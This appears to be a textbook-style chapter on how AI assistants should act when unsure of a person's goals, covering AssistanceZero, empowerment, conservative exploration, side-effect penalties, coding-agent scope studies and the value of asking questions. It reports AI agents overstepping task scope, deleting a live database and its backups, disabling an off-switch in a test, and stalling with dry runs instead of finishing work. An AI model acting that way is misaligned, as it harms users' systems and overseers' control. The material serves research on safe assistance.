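Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard form of reinforcement learning that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. PPO easily learned to build a house when given the blueprint. Without the blueprint, their basic version of PPO made no net progress on the house. The simulated person needed 203 actions with this assistant and 200 without it.

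They think the reward was too noisy to learn from. The reward depends on the person's actions as well as the assistant's, and even a sensible guess about the house sometimes loses a point. Early in training, the assistant places and breaks blocks with little idea of what is right, so most of its building is wrong. The clearest pattern in the data is that building loses points, so the assistant learns to stop building. After that, it has few chances to discover that better-informed building would earn points.

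This inaction differs from sensible waiting because the Minecraft assistant had useful work available throughout the game. Someone who saw only that the assistant rarely acted could easily mistake the training failure for caution. One way to distinguish the two is to check whether the assistant helps more as the goal becomes clearer.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for correct placement, raised its share of the house to 7.2%. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the changed reward could be dangerous, because an assistant could gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

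### Separating prediction from action

Their solution, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the house separately from learning what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules of its game, so it can work out the result of any move. An assistant can't do this, because the reward depends on a blueprint it can't see and the next state depends on what the person does. AssistanceZero's network therefore has four outputs, or heads, all computed from the history of the game so far:

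- The policy head gives a probability to each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come.
- The reward-parameter head predicts the blueprint, as a probability for each block type at each location.
- The human-action head predicts what the person will do next.

The reward-parameter head handles the huge number of possible houses by producing 1,100 small distributions, one for each location, instead of listing whole houses. These are enough to estimate the reward for placing a block, since that reward depends only on what belongs where the block is placed.

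To choose an action, the program searches a tree of possible futures. It picks an assistant action that has done well so far or been tried little, favouring those the policy head rates highly. It then draws a human action from its predictions, works out the new state of the blocks, and estimates the reward by averaging over its predictions of the blueprint. It repeats these steps until it reaches a position it has not examined, where the value head estimates the remaining reward. The program uses the result to update its estimates back up the tree. After many such searches, it favours the actions it has tried most often.

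The simulated person's action goes into the history, so the predicted blueprint can change during the search. This lets the assistant plan for what it will learn later, which hindsight optimisation can't do.

After a batch of games, training adjusts the policy head to match the search results, the value head to predict the rewards that followed, and the other two heads to predict the blueprint and the person's actions. The training program has the true blueprint, though the assistant does not, so the network learns something about houses from every step, including those where the assistant did nothing. An extra term keeps the network from fitting too closely to the latest houses. In a smaller test, removing that term cut the assistant's share of the building from 25% to 18%, and removing the network's memory of earlier steps cut it to about zero.

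Working with the same simulated person that PPO had failed to help, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training and used only the policy head. So its advantage over PPO came from better training, and the trained assistant kept that advantage without spending extra computing time on search.

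### Choosing the simulated person

All this training needs a human model to play the other part. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight and compared them with recordings of real people. In this table, which shows the best version of each imitation-based type, a lower prediction error means that the model gave more probability to what people really did:

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes |
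|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% |
| Reward-seeking, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 17% | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 44% | 75% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% |

The PPO model, which approximates noisily rational choice, predicted people worst and built far too efficiently. The imitation model learned from only 18 recorded games by five people. It predicted single actions well, but its small errors added up over a game and it finished too little. piKL, which adds search to imitation, produced a model that chose likely human actions and progressed at about a human pace.

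Laidlaw and colleagues then used each model to train an assistant, and tested every assistant with all eight models. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the reward-seeking models produced the worst. Training only with superhumanly quick partners exposes an assistant to little of the hesitation and error common in real people.

### Results with simulated and real people

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the piKL model in the table. Working alone, this simulated person took an average of 245 actions to finish 90% of the house. With AssistanceZero, it took 179 actions and finished slightly more of the house, and the assistant did about 26% of the building. With an assistant that had learned to predict human actions, as code-completion tools do, the simulated person took 240 actions. Further training that assistant to imitate an expert human assistant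 made no real difference, as the simulated person still took 241 actions.

Sixteen real people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. The order varied, and they were told nothing about the assistants. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the expert.

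The ratings are good evidence that an assistant trained on simulated people can help real ones. They are weaker evidence about imitation in general, because the expert examples came from only about nine games. Mistakes in the game also do unusually little harm. The reward counts only correct and incorrect blocks, the blueprint never changes, and either player can break a misplaced block, so the assistant can safely act on a probability only slightly above one half. In the desk example, the same rule would lead the assistant to shred the pile at a probability of 0.8, even though shredding can't be undone.

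### Widening the person's options

An assistant can also help without estimating a reward at all, by giving the person more control over what happens next. Researchers call this control empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) measures it as the mutual information between the person's present action aᴴ and a later state s⁺:

I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s) = average of log [P(s⁺ | s, aᴴ) / P(s⁺ | s)]

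The quantity is large if knowing the person's action makes it much easier to predict the later state of the world. Suppose a heavy box blocks both drawers of the desk, and the person is equally likely to reach for either. Neither drawer opens, so knowing the action doesn't change the prediction, and the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If the assistant moves the box, the drawer the person reaches for opens. Knowing the action then raises the probability of the actual outcome from 0.5 to 1, so the ratio is 2 and its logarithm is one bit. The assistant can tell that moving the box is useful without knowing what the person keeps in the drawers.

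The paper's method trains two predictors of later states, only one of which receives the person's action as input. The assistant's reward is the gap between their scores, and the assistant learns to keep that gap large over time. The gap depends on how the person behaves, so the assistant gets little reward for options the person never uses.

A theorem in the paper connects empowerment to reward. For a noisily rational person and a sufficiently long planning horizon, it shows that

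√E ≤ (β/e) · J

E is the total empowerment, J is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, and β here describes how reliably the person chooses. High empowerment therefore guarantees that J is not too low. The proof assumes that every state can be reached and that rewards are spread evenly over all states, so a person is as likely to want the papers on the floor as in a folder. This is reasonable for an assistant that knows nothing about the person's goals, but most assistants know something. The guarantee also covers only the average over possible people, so it may not hold for a person who is far from average.

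The tests of the assistant used only simulated people. In one, it moved blocks out of the way of a person walking to a goal. With two blocks it did about as well as an older empowerment method, though it learned more slowly, and with more blocks it did much better. In the cooking game Overcooked, it scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, against 69 for an assistant acting at random and 39 for one that inferred a reward. Because the reward-inferring assistant did worse than random, its low score is weak evidence against inferring rewards in general.

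One of the Overcooked games shows a weakness of the approach. The assistant waited for the simulated cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was already nearly full. This gave the cook's actions more influence, but filling the second pot might have produced a meal sooner.

A more serious problem arises when a person wants to give up options. The paper's example is a family deciding to have a child, which leaves them fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that tries to keep their options open would get in the way. Similarly, someone who clears a desk to concentrate may want their phone locked in a drawer, but this assistant would have a reason to leave it within reach. It could help only by treating the person's request as evidence of what they want, and the method was designed to avoid that inference.

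## Limiting the damage of a wrong guess

Mistakes in the building game are easy to fix, but shredding a wanted pile loses 100. Suppose the desk assistant can't ask. If p is the probability that the pile is junk, its three actions have these average values:

- Shred: 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100
- Box: 6p − 2(1 − p) = 8p − 2
- Leave: 0

Boxing is better than leaving above p = 0.25, and shredding is better than boxing only above 98/102, or about 0.961. The belief of 0.96 after the envelope falls just short of that, so the assistant should still box the pile. An assistant without a box would behave quite differently:

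| Probability that the pile is junk | Best action without a box | Best action with a box |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Leave | Leave |
| 0.25 to 0.909 | Leave | Box |
| 0.909 to 0.961 | Shred | Box |
| Above 0.961 | Shred | Shred |

If every value of p is equally common and the assistant's beliefs are accurate, an assistant that can only leave or shred earns 0.45 a pile on average. Adding the box raises the average to 2.33. With the box but no shredder, the average is 2.25, so the irreversible action adds only 0.08 a pile, and even that depends on accurate beliefs. If the assistant gives some piles a 0.97 probability of being junk but only 90% of them are, shredding those piles loses 1 each on average, while boxing them would have gained 5.2.

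Boxing the papers helps less if they are hard to get back. If the assistant sends the box to a storage unit across town, so that boxing a wanted pile loses 20 instead of 2, boxing is better than leaving the pile where it is only when p is above 0.77.

### Trying new things on a budget

The desk calculation assumes that the payoff of every outcome is known, but an assistant often can't know how well a new way of working will suit the person until it tries it. It may still know a baseline policy, an acceptable way of acting that it can always return to, such as carrying the mugs away and leaving all papers where they are. Conservative exploration limits how far the assistant may fall behind that baseline while it tries alternatives.

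Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, studied this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Their example is a company that wants to test new web pages but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any time. The learner must satisfy this constraint:

total reward after t rounds ≥ (1 − α) × total baseline reward after t rounds, for every t

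Here α is the share the company is willing to lose. In the main version of the problem, both totals use the options' average rewards, so bad luck alone doesn't break the constraint.

Suppose the baseline earns 0.6 a round, α is 0.1, and a new option might earn nothing. The constraint requires an average of at least 0.54 a round, so each baseline round earns 0.06 more than required. A trial that earns nothing falls 0.54 short. Nine baseline rounds therefore allow one trial. After all ten rounds, the learner has earned at least 5.4, which is 90% of the 6 that the baseline would have earned.

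Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps:

1. For each option, it uses the results so far to calculate a range that very probably contains the option's average reward.
2. It picks the option whose range has the highest upper end, since that option might be the best.
3. It calculates a pessimistic total for all rounds so far and the proposed one, using the lower end of each option's range.
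4. If this total satisfies the constraint, it tries the option. Otherwise it uses the baseline for that round.

Trials use less of the budget as evidence comes in. Once the lower end of the new option's estimated range reaches 0.3, a trial uses only 0.24 of the budget, which four baseline rounds can replace. Above 0.54, trials use none of the budget. The algorithm also recalculates the pessimistic value of earlier trials, so good results restore some of the budget those trials used.

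The ranges narrow slowly. With the simplest formula that Wu and colleagues give, one new option and 95% confidence, an option that has averaged 0.9 over 100 trials still has a lower end of about 0.32. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, found that relying on these pessimistic lower ends causes most of the delay. In a simulation, a version that could check the constraint exactly lost almost no more than a learner with no constraint, while the ordinary version lost much more. They reduced the losses by replacing the pessimistic total for past rounds with the rewards the learner had actually received, with an allowance for luck. When the most promising option is too risky, their algorithm also looks for a safe option worth trying before it returns to the baseline. Checking the constraint only at set dates, as a manager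 might, reduced the losses further.

A simpler plan is to use the baseline until the budget can cover all the losses that learning might cause, and then start experimenting. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor that grows as α shrinks, whereas mixing trials with baseline rounds only adds a term to it. They also prove that some added regret is unavoidable. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the approach to problems where the best option depends on the situation, such as which advert to show which visitor. In this version, the extra regret from being cautious stays below a fixed limit, whereas the limit that Wu and colleagues proved grows with time.

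### Losses that a budget can't cover

A budget allows a large loss if enough small gains have come before it. Suppose the desk assistant's baseline is to box piles at p = 0.8, which earns 4.4 a pile, and α is again 0.1. Each boxed pile adds 0.44 to the budget. The worst result of shredding a pile is −100, so after 237 boxed piles the constraint would allow the assistant to shred one as an experiment. The total would stay above 90% of the baseline, but the person might have lost a signed contract that the earlier tidying doesn't replace.

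If the loss reduces the reward the assistant can get later, for instance because the person stops using it, further baseline rounds can't rebuild the budget. The assistant also can't count a loss it doesn't know about. Someone may not look for a shredded paper for a year, and until then the assistant would keep using a budget it no longer had. It makes more sense to use the budget only for trials the person can reverse, and to treat irreversible actions separately, for example by relying on a mentor, a person whose choice is safe to copy.

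Reversible trials can also cause trouble when one action affects the next. In a bandit problem, every round starts from the same position. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that in most other problems an action can be harmless now but leave the learner unable to keep to the constraint later. Going back to the baseline may not help, because it now starts from a worse position. Suppose the desk assistant tries filing papers by colour. Nothing goes wrong that day, but from then on the person can't find anything. If the assistant returns to its baseline of carrying mugs, the files stay in the wrong order, and each day is worth less than if the assistant had never touched them.

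Their algorithm therefore checks whole policies instead of single actions. It estimates ranges for the rewards and for how each action changes the situation, then finds the policy that would be best if the most favourable estimates were right. If a cautious estimate of that policy's reward satisfies the constraint, the algorithm follows the policy for a while. If not, it follows the baseline.

The guarantee assumes that every policy will eventually visit every possible situation, so no mistake can trap the learner permanently. That assumption is reasonable if a folder is misfiled, since somebody will eventually put it back, but false if the folder is shredded.

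### Penalties for side effects

Both the desk calculation and the budget need a reward that includes what the person cares about. If nobody has mentioned the papers, a reward for clearing the desk gives the assistant no reason to spare them. Destroying them would be a side effect, a change that the task did not call for and that the person may care about. Several researchers have tried to prevent side effects by penalising change in general:

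adjusted reward = task reward − λ · d(s; s′)

Here s is the state after the assistant acts, s′ is a state to compare it with, d measures how far the two differ, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the aim with two tasks. A robot crossing a room should go around a vase, but a robot making an omelette should still break the eggs. The penalty therefore has to outweigh the few seconds the first robot would save by not going around the vase, but not the value of the omelette.

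One possible measure is whether the robot could get back to s′. But a robot that has already broken one vase can't get back, so breaking ninety-nine more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure how many states the robot has made harder to reach. Their measure, relative reachability, is:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The quantity reach(s; x) is 1 if the robot is already in state x, γ if it can get there in one step, γ² if it needs two, and 0 if it can never get there, where γ is slightly below 1.

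Suppose the only thing that can change on the desk is where the pile is, and γ is 0.9:

| Reachability of | With the pile on the desk | With the pile in the box | With the pile shredded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile on the desk | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Pile in the box | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Pile shredded | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

Compared with leaving the pile, boxing it has a penalty of 0.1/3, or about 0.03, and shredding it has one of (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63. Suppose nobody has told the assistant that papers can matter, so it gives shredding the full task reward of 10 and boxing 6. Without a penalty, it shreds every pile. With λ = 10, shredding is worth 3.7 and boxing 5.7, so it boxes the pile, even though it still doesn't know that papers can matter.

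Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals and penalises any change in how well the agent could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|, over all auxiliary goals i

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could still earn on goal i if it took action a now, and ∅ means doing nothing. The scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅) over all the goals, which keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward.

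The auxiliary goals don't have to include the one the designer forgot. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, so an agent that protects some of those goals will usually protect the others. Turner and colleagues used random goals in small grid worlds, and as few as five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single random goal in much larger worlds based on the Game of Life, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

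The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off can pursue nearly every goal better. In one of the 2019 tests, an agent penalised only for losses disabled its off-switch. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains also discourages useful changes.

Both methods measure what the agent can still do, which is only a rough guide to what the person can still do. If the assistant locks a drawer and keeps the key, it loses almost nothing by either measure, but the person can no longer open the drawer.

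### The choice of comparison state

Many failures of these penalties come from the choice of s′. Researchers have tested three main options, and each can make the agent behave badly:

| State used for comparison | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was when the agent started | The agent prevents changes that other people want. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. |
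| The world as it would be if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own task. It earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt. |
| The world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent ignores delayed harm, such as putting a vase on a belt that will drop it later. |

The agent put the vase back to end a penalty. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a change, and the penalty continued for as long as the vase stayed whole. Measuring only the effect of the latest action removes this incentive, because the agent is penalized for each change only once. To catch delayed harm, the agent has to simulate what would happen next with and without that action. With this correction, both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoided the failures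 in the tests by Krakovna and colleagues.

The correction also has a drawback. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the whole penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, so it gains nothing by closing the door behind it. A good comparison would discourage the agent from undoing its task but encourage it to clean up after itself, and Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing one does both.

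Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If a car's driving system does nothing on a winding road, the car crashes. Spilling coffee on the seats adds no damage compared with a crash, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

Lindner and colleagues also describe failures that a better comparison state would not fix. In a chemical plant, a penalty on the total mass of waste could favour a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. A penalty on all change would discourage the plant from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if doing so cost nothing. When small actions have large and unpredictable effects, every action looks like a major change, so the agent either does nothing or has a penalty too weak to prevent real harm.

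The weight λ is hard to set even when the measure works. On the desk, λ must be above 6.7 for the assistant to choose the box over the shredder. But if the person asks it to shred the pile, and doing so is worth 10, it will obey only if λ is below 15.8. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. A designer who went straight from 20 to 5 would turn an assistant that refuses to shred anything into one that shreds everything. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the weight automatically, raising it after each bad outcome and lowering it after each good one. This method suits frequent small harms better than a rare irreversible one.

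Computing relative reachability exactly requires comparing every pair of states, so it's practical only in very small worlds. But a rough estimate of how many options an action closes off can be useful even if the assistant doesn't subtract it from a reward. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the agent should ask its designer for guidance.

### Coding agents with vague instructions

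Agents built on language models mostly work without an explicit penalty for side effects, and the model judges how much an instruction covers. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 kinds of task involved in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or undoing a release. They based each on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

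For each kind of task, the researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction, making 2,208 prompts. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified its target (four levels), and whether the action affected a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread (two levels). The system itself and the correct action stayed the same across the 32 versions. The agents worked in isolated containers and could run commands without approval. A program compared the system before and after each run to check whether the agent had changed the wrong thing or more than it should have.

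In 55.8 to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted, it crossed at least one of these boundaries. Agents often stopped without acting, so the figures for all runs are lower:

| Agent and model | Safe success, all runs | Crossed a boundary, all runs | Crossed a boundary when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 28% | 58% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 25% | 32% | 56% |
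| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 37% | 46% | 56% |
| Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 27% | 56% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 16% | 33% | 68% |

The last column is about the same for every agent except Codex. The agents with the fewest violations acted less often but were no more careful when they did act. DeepSeek-v4 had both the most successes and the most violations because it acted in 83% of its runs.

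Leaving the target unclear did the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were safe successes. This fell to 8.6% when the instruction used a phrase that fitted several things, like "the old one". The agents typically picked a plausible candidate from the context. Leaving the intended action vague did less harm, reducing safe successes from 50.9% to 29.4%, since an agent given a clear target can often work out what to do with it.

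Cues about how far damage could spread made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. The desk example shows why these rates should have differed. If shredding a wanted pile loses only 10, an assistant without a box should shred when p is above 0.5. With a loss of 100 the threshold rises to 0.909, and with a loss of 1,000 it rises to 0.990. When unsure of the target, an agent that considered the possible loss would hold back more often on a shared system.

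The comparison probably makes the agents look somewhat more careless than they were, because some instructions for shared systems stated everything the agent needed, so acting was correct. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that two levels make a weaker test than four. But agents that did act were hardly more accurate on shared systems, with safe successes in 43.0% of runs against 42.4% on contained ones.

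The kind of system mattered more than the warning. Agents exceeded the scope of the task in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs when the task was to change a single object, such as a file or a ticket. They did so in 59.8% of runs when the task involved controlling deployment and traffic, and in 77.2% when it involved shared infrastructure, where one setting can affect many services. This suggests limiting what an agent's tools can reach, because agents aren't more careful when the task is more dangerous.

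Each task also had only one approved outcome, so the program may have marked some defensible choices as violations. The study covered only three models, two of them small versions. It is good evidence that agents in use in 2026 guessed targets, but not that every newer model does.

### Keeping a way back

A backup changes the desk calculation much as the box does. Suppose the assistant scans the papers before shredding them, a good scan reduces the loss on a wanted pile to 2, and 5% of scans fail. The average loss from shredding a wanted pile then falls from 100 to 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9, and shredding becomes better than boxing above p = 0.55. If half the scans fail, the threshold rises to 0.92, so the assistant should check the scans before it relies on them.

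The backup must also be somewhere the assistant can't damage it. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which supplied software to car-rental businesses. A coding agent was reportedly working on a task meant for a test system when it deleted the company's live database and the backups of the storage volume.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for backups. It describes a system that saves an agent's files and working context at every step. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, restore both, and continue with a note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, this raised the success rate of the language model GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. When the system restored the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9%, below the rate without any rewinding, apparently because the agent's memory no longer matched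 the state of its files.

In one task, a wrong setting caused a program to overwrite six test files that the agent was supposed to preserve. An agent that could only continue from that point wrote replacements that behaved like the originals but had different contents. Another agent started over 26 times, which restored the files but discarded its good repairs, and it never met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind went back to just before the mistake, kept its earlier repairs and finished the task.

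In these tests, the agent learned from the environment when its work had failed and which requirement it had missed first. A person with an unusual preference may say nothing, or notice the problem only weeks later. Backups therefore need to last as long as people normally take to discover a mistake.

That delay can also provide evidence. Suppose the assistant boxes a pile at p = 0.8 and expects that a person who wants the papers has a 90% chance of looking for them within a month. If nobody has looked after a month, the probability that the pile is junk rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.976, which is above the threshold for shredding. If the chance of looking was only 70%, the probability rises to just 0.93, and the assistant should keep the box. Acting in stages can therefore justify an irreversible step that would have been reckless at the start, provided the assistant has a realistic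 estimate of how soon people would notice the change.

Companies limit the loss from a bad web page by trying new pages on a small share of visitors first. Wu and colleagues point out that a small difference between two pages may take too long to detect this way, and that a company that stops the test early may miss an improvement. An assistant with a single user can instead try its guess on a small part of the task, such as reorganising one drawer before the whole office.

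Drafts and dry runs let the person see what the assistant plans to do before it takes an irreversible step. A mistake in an unsent email, for example, harms no one. But a dry run helps only if the person sees the result and can respond to it. In the tests by Ji and colleagues, OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini ended 25.7% of its runs with a plan, analysis or dry run and no clear question. It did no damage in these runs, but it left the task undone and didn't tell the user what information was missing.

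Restoring files doesn't reverse what an agent has done elsewhere, such as sending a message or making a payment. An agent that returns to a point before a payment may even pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security analysis of five agent frameworks that demonstrated double payments and unauthorised mail forwarding after a restore. One remedy is to keep a log of outside effects that survives the restore, so the agent can check whether it has already paid. AgentRewind avoids repeating the actions it keeps by restoring their results from its log, but it can't cancel anything that has already left the workspace.

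When an agent can't undo an outside effect, the usual substitute is a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction. The agent can record one for each remote change and carry them out if it has to roll back. This works only if a suitable action exists and succeeds. A correction can't make someone forget a private email, for example. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, counts only 27 of 435 entries as covering rollback and finds none that measured how well recovery worked.

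## Whether to ask or go ahead

If the desk assistant can ask about the pile, it has to compare the interruption, which loses 3, with how much the answer would improve the result. That improvement depends on what the assistant would do without an answer. It is much larger if the assistant would otherwise leave the pile alone than if it would otherwise box it.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information, the expected improvement in later decisions, is an idea from the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to assistants built on language models. The calculation has four steps:

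1. The assistant finds the value of acting at once, V(b) = max over actions a of Σ b(θ) R(a; θ). Here R(a; θ) is what action a is worth to a person with preference parameters θ.
2. For each answer y that the person might give to a question q, it works out its new belief b_y and the value V(b_y) of the best action under that belief.
3. It averages these values over the possible answers and subtracts the value of acting at once: VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b).
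4. It asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts.

If the chance that the pile is junk is p = 0.8, a true answer is worth 8 on average, because the assistant can shred junk for 10 and leave wanted papers for 0. If the assistant can only shred the pile or leave it, the best it can do without asking is worth 0, so the answer adds 8. If it can also box the pile, the best it can do without asking is worth 4.4, so the answer adds only 3.6. Subtracting 3 for the burden of asking leaves a net gain of 5 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

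The same calculation at other probabilities, with the box available, gives these values:

| p (junk) | Leave | Box | Shred | Ask, after its cost | Value of the answer, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 | −78 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | −56 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4.4 | −12 | 5 | 3.6 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 5.68 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 3.92 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 5.84 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2 |

Asking is worth 10p − 3 on average, which is more than boxing (8p − 2) when p is above 0.5 and more than shredding (110p − 100) when p is below 0.97. The assistant should therefore leave the pile alone when p is below 0.25, box it from 0.25 to 0.5, ask from 0.5 to 0.97, and shred it above 0.97.

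A question and a reversible action are largely substitutes. An assistant that could only leave or shred earned 0.45 a pile, averaged over all values of p. Adding the box raised that to 2.33, adding the question instead raised it to about 2.5, and adding both raised it only slightly further. An assistant therefore has much more reason to ask when it has no reversible option.

Leaving aside the time and trouble of asking, a question can't lower the expected value of the assistant's decision, because the assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) states this result for perfect information, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove it for any answer that leaves the available actions and their payoffs unchanged. But an assistant gains nothing by asking if it would box the pile whatever the person said.

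Real answers are often less useful than the true answer assumed here. Suppose one reply in five is "whatever you think". At p = 0.8, the value of asking then falls from 3.6 to 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.88, which is too low to justify the question. Wrong answers are worse, because some lead the assistant to shred papers the person wanted. Each percentage point of error lowers the original 3.6 by 0.28, so asking is not worthwhile here if the person is wrong more than about 2% of the time.

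### Thresholds in an email assistant

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described thresholds of this kind for LookOut, a program that worked with Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on this estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

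Horvitz gives each choice one value if the user has the goal G and another if not. The expected value of acting (A) is

p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, not G)

and the formulas for doing nothing and for starting a dialogue (D) have the same form. Each is a straight line when plotted against p, and the best choice is whichever line is highest. The lines for dialogue and action cross at

p* = [u(D, not G) − u(A, not G)] / {[u(D, not G) − u(A, not G)] + [u(A, G) − u(D, G)]}

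In the desk example, G means that the person wants the pile gone. Compared with shredding, asking saves 97 if the person wants the papers and loses 3 if they don't, so shredding is the better choice only when the probability of G is above p* = 97/100. Below a second, lower threshold, doing nothing is better than asking.

The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. It is less of a nuisance on a large screen, which lowers the threshold. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to provide wanted help is then worse. If LookOut couldn't find an exact date in a message, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest.

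LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. A threshold is easier to set than four or six values, but it suits only one set of payoffs. If shredding a wanted pile loses 10 instead of 100, the threshold for shredding without asking falls from 0.97 to 0.7, and if it loses 1,000, the threshold rises to 0.997. An assistant told to ask until it is 90% sure would ask too often about unimportant papers and too rarely about contracts.

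Dong and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a correct answer earned 1 for naming an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. Each question carried the same penalty in both versions. In the example they describe, their assistant kept asking about the disease for several rounds after an assistant with a fixed confidence threshold had stopped. Across this game, flight recommendations and online shopping, their assistant matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without being tuned itself.

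Horvitz assigns a single number to the value of a dialogue in each case. The value-of-information calculation instead derives that number from what the assistant would do after each answer, so it can also compare different questions.

### Informative questions that change nothing

Many assistants choose questions by information gain, the expected reduction in entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) lists both a version of information gain and the value of information as ways to choose questions. The two measures can give different results even for a single question.

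The desk assistant is equally unsure at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8. The entropy is 0.72 bits in both cases, and a true answer removes all of it, but the answer is worth 2 at p = 0.2 and 3.6 at p = 0.8. At p = 0.96 the entropy is only 0.24 bits, yet the answer is worth 3.92, the most in the table. Boxing and shredding are then almost equally good choices, and the assistant would lose a lot by shredding wrongly.

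A question can also be worth nothing even if the answer removes much of the uncertainty. Suppose the assistant believes with probability 0.8 that the pile is junk, and asks whether the papers come from last year's project. A yes, which it expects with probability 0.75, would raise that belief to 0.95, and a no would lower it to 0.35. The answer removes 0.27 bits on average, more than a third of the uncertainty. But if the assistant has to act on that answer alone, it should box the pile whether the answer is yes or no. The average value after the answer is 0.75 × 5.6 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 4.4, the same as the value of boxing without it.

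*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses, in which a person or a simulated person knows things missing from the records. A solver calculates whether each missing fact could change the best plan. In one task, the assistant chooses ingredients for sweets. Learning the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the assistant loses nothing by not asking about it. Learning the price of maltose does change the best recipe.

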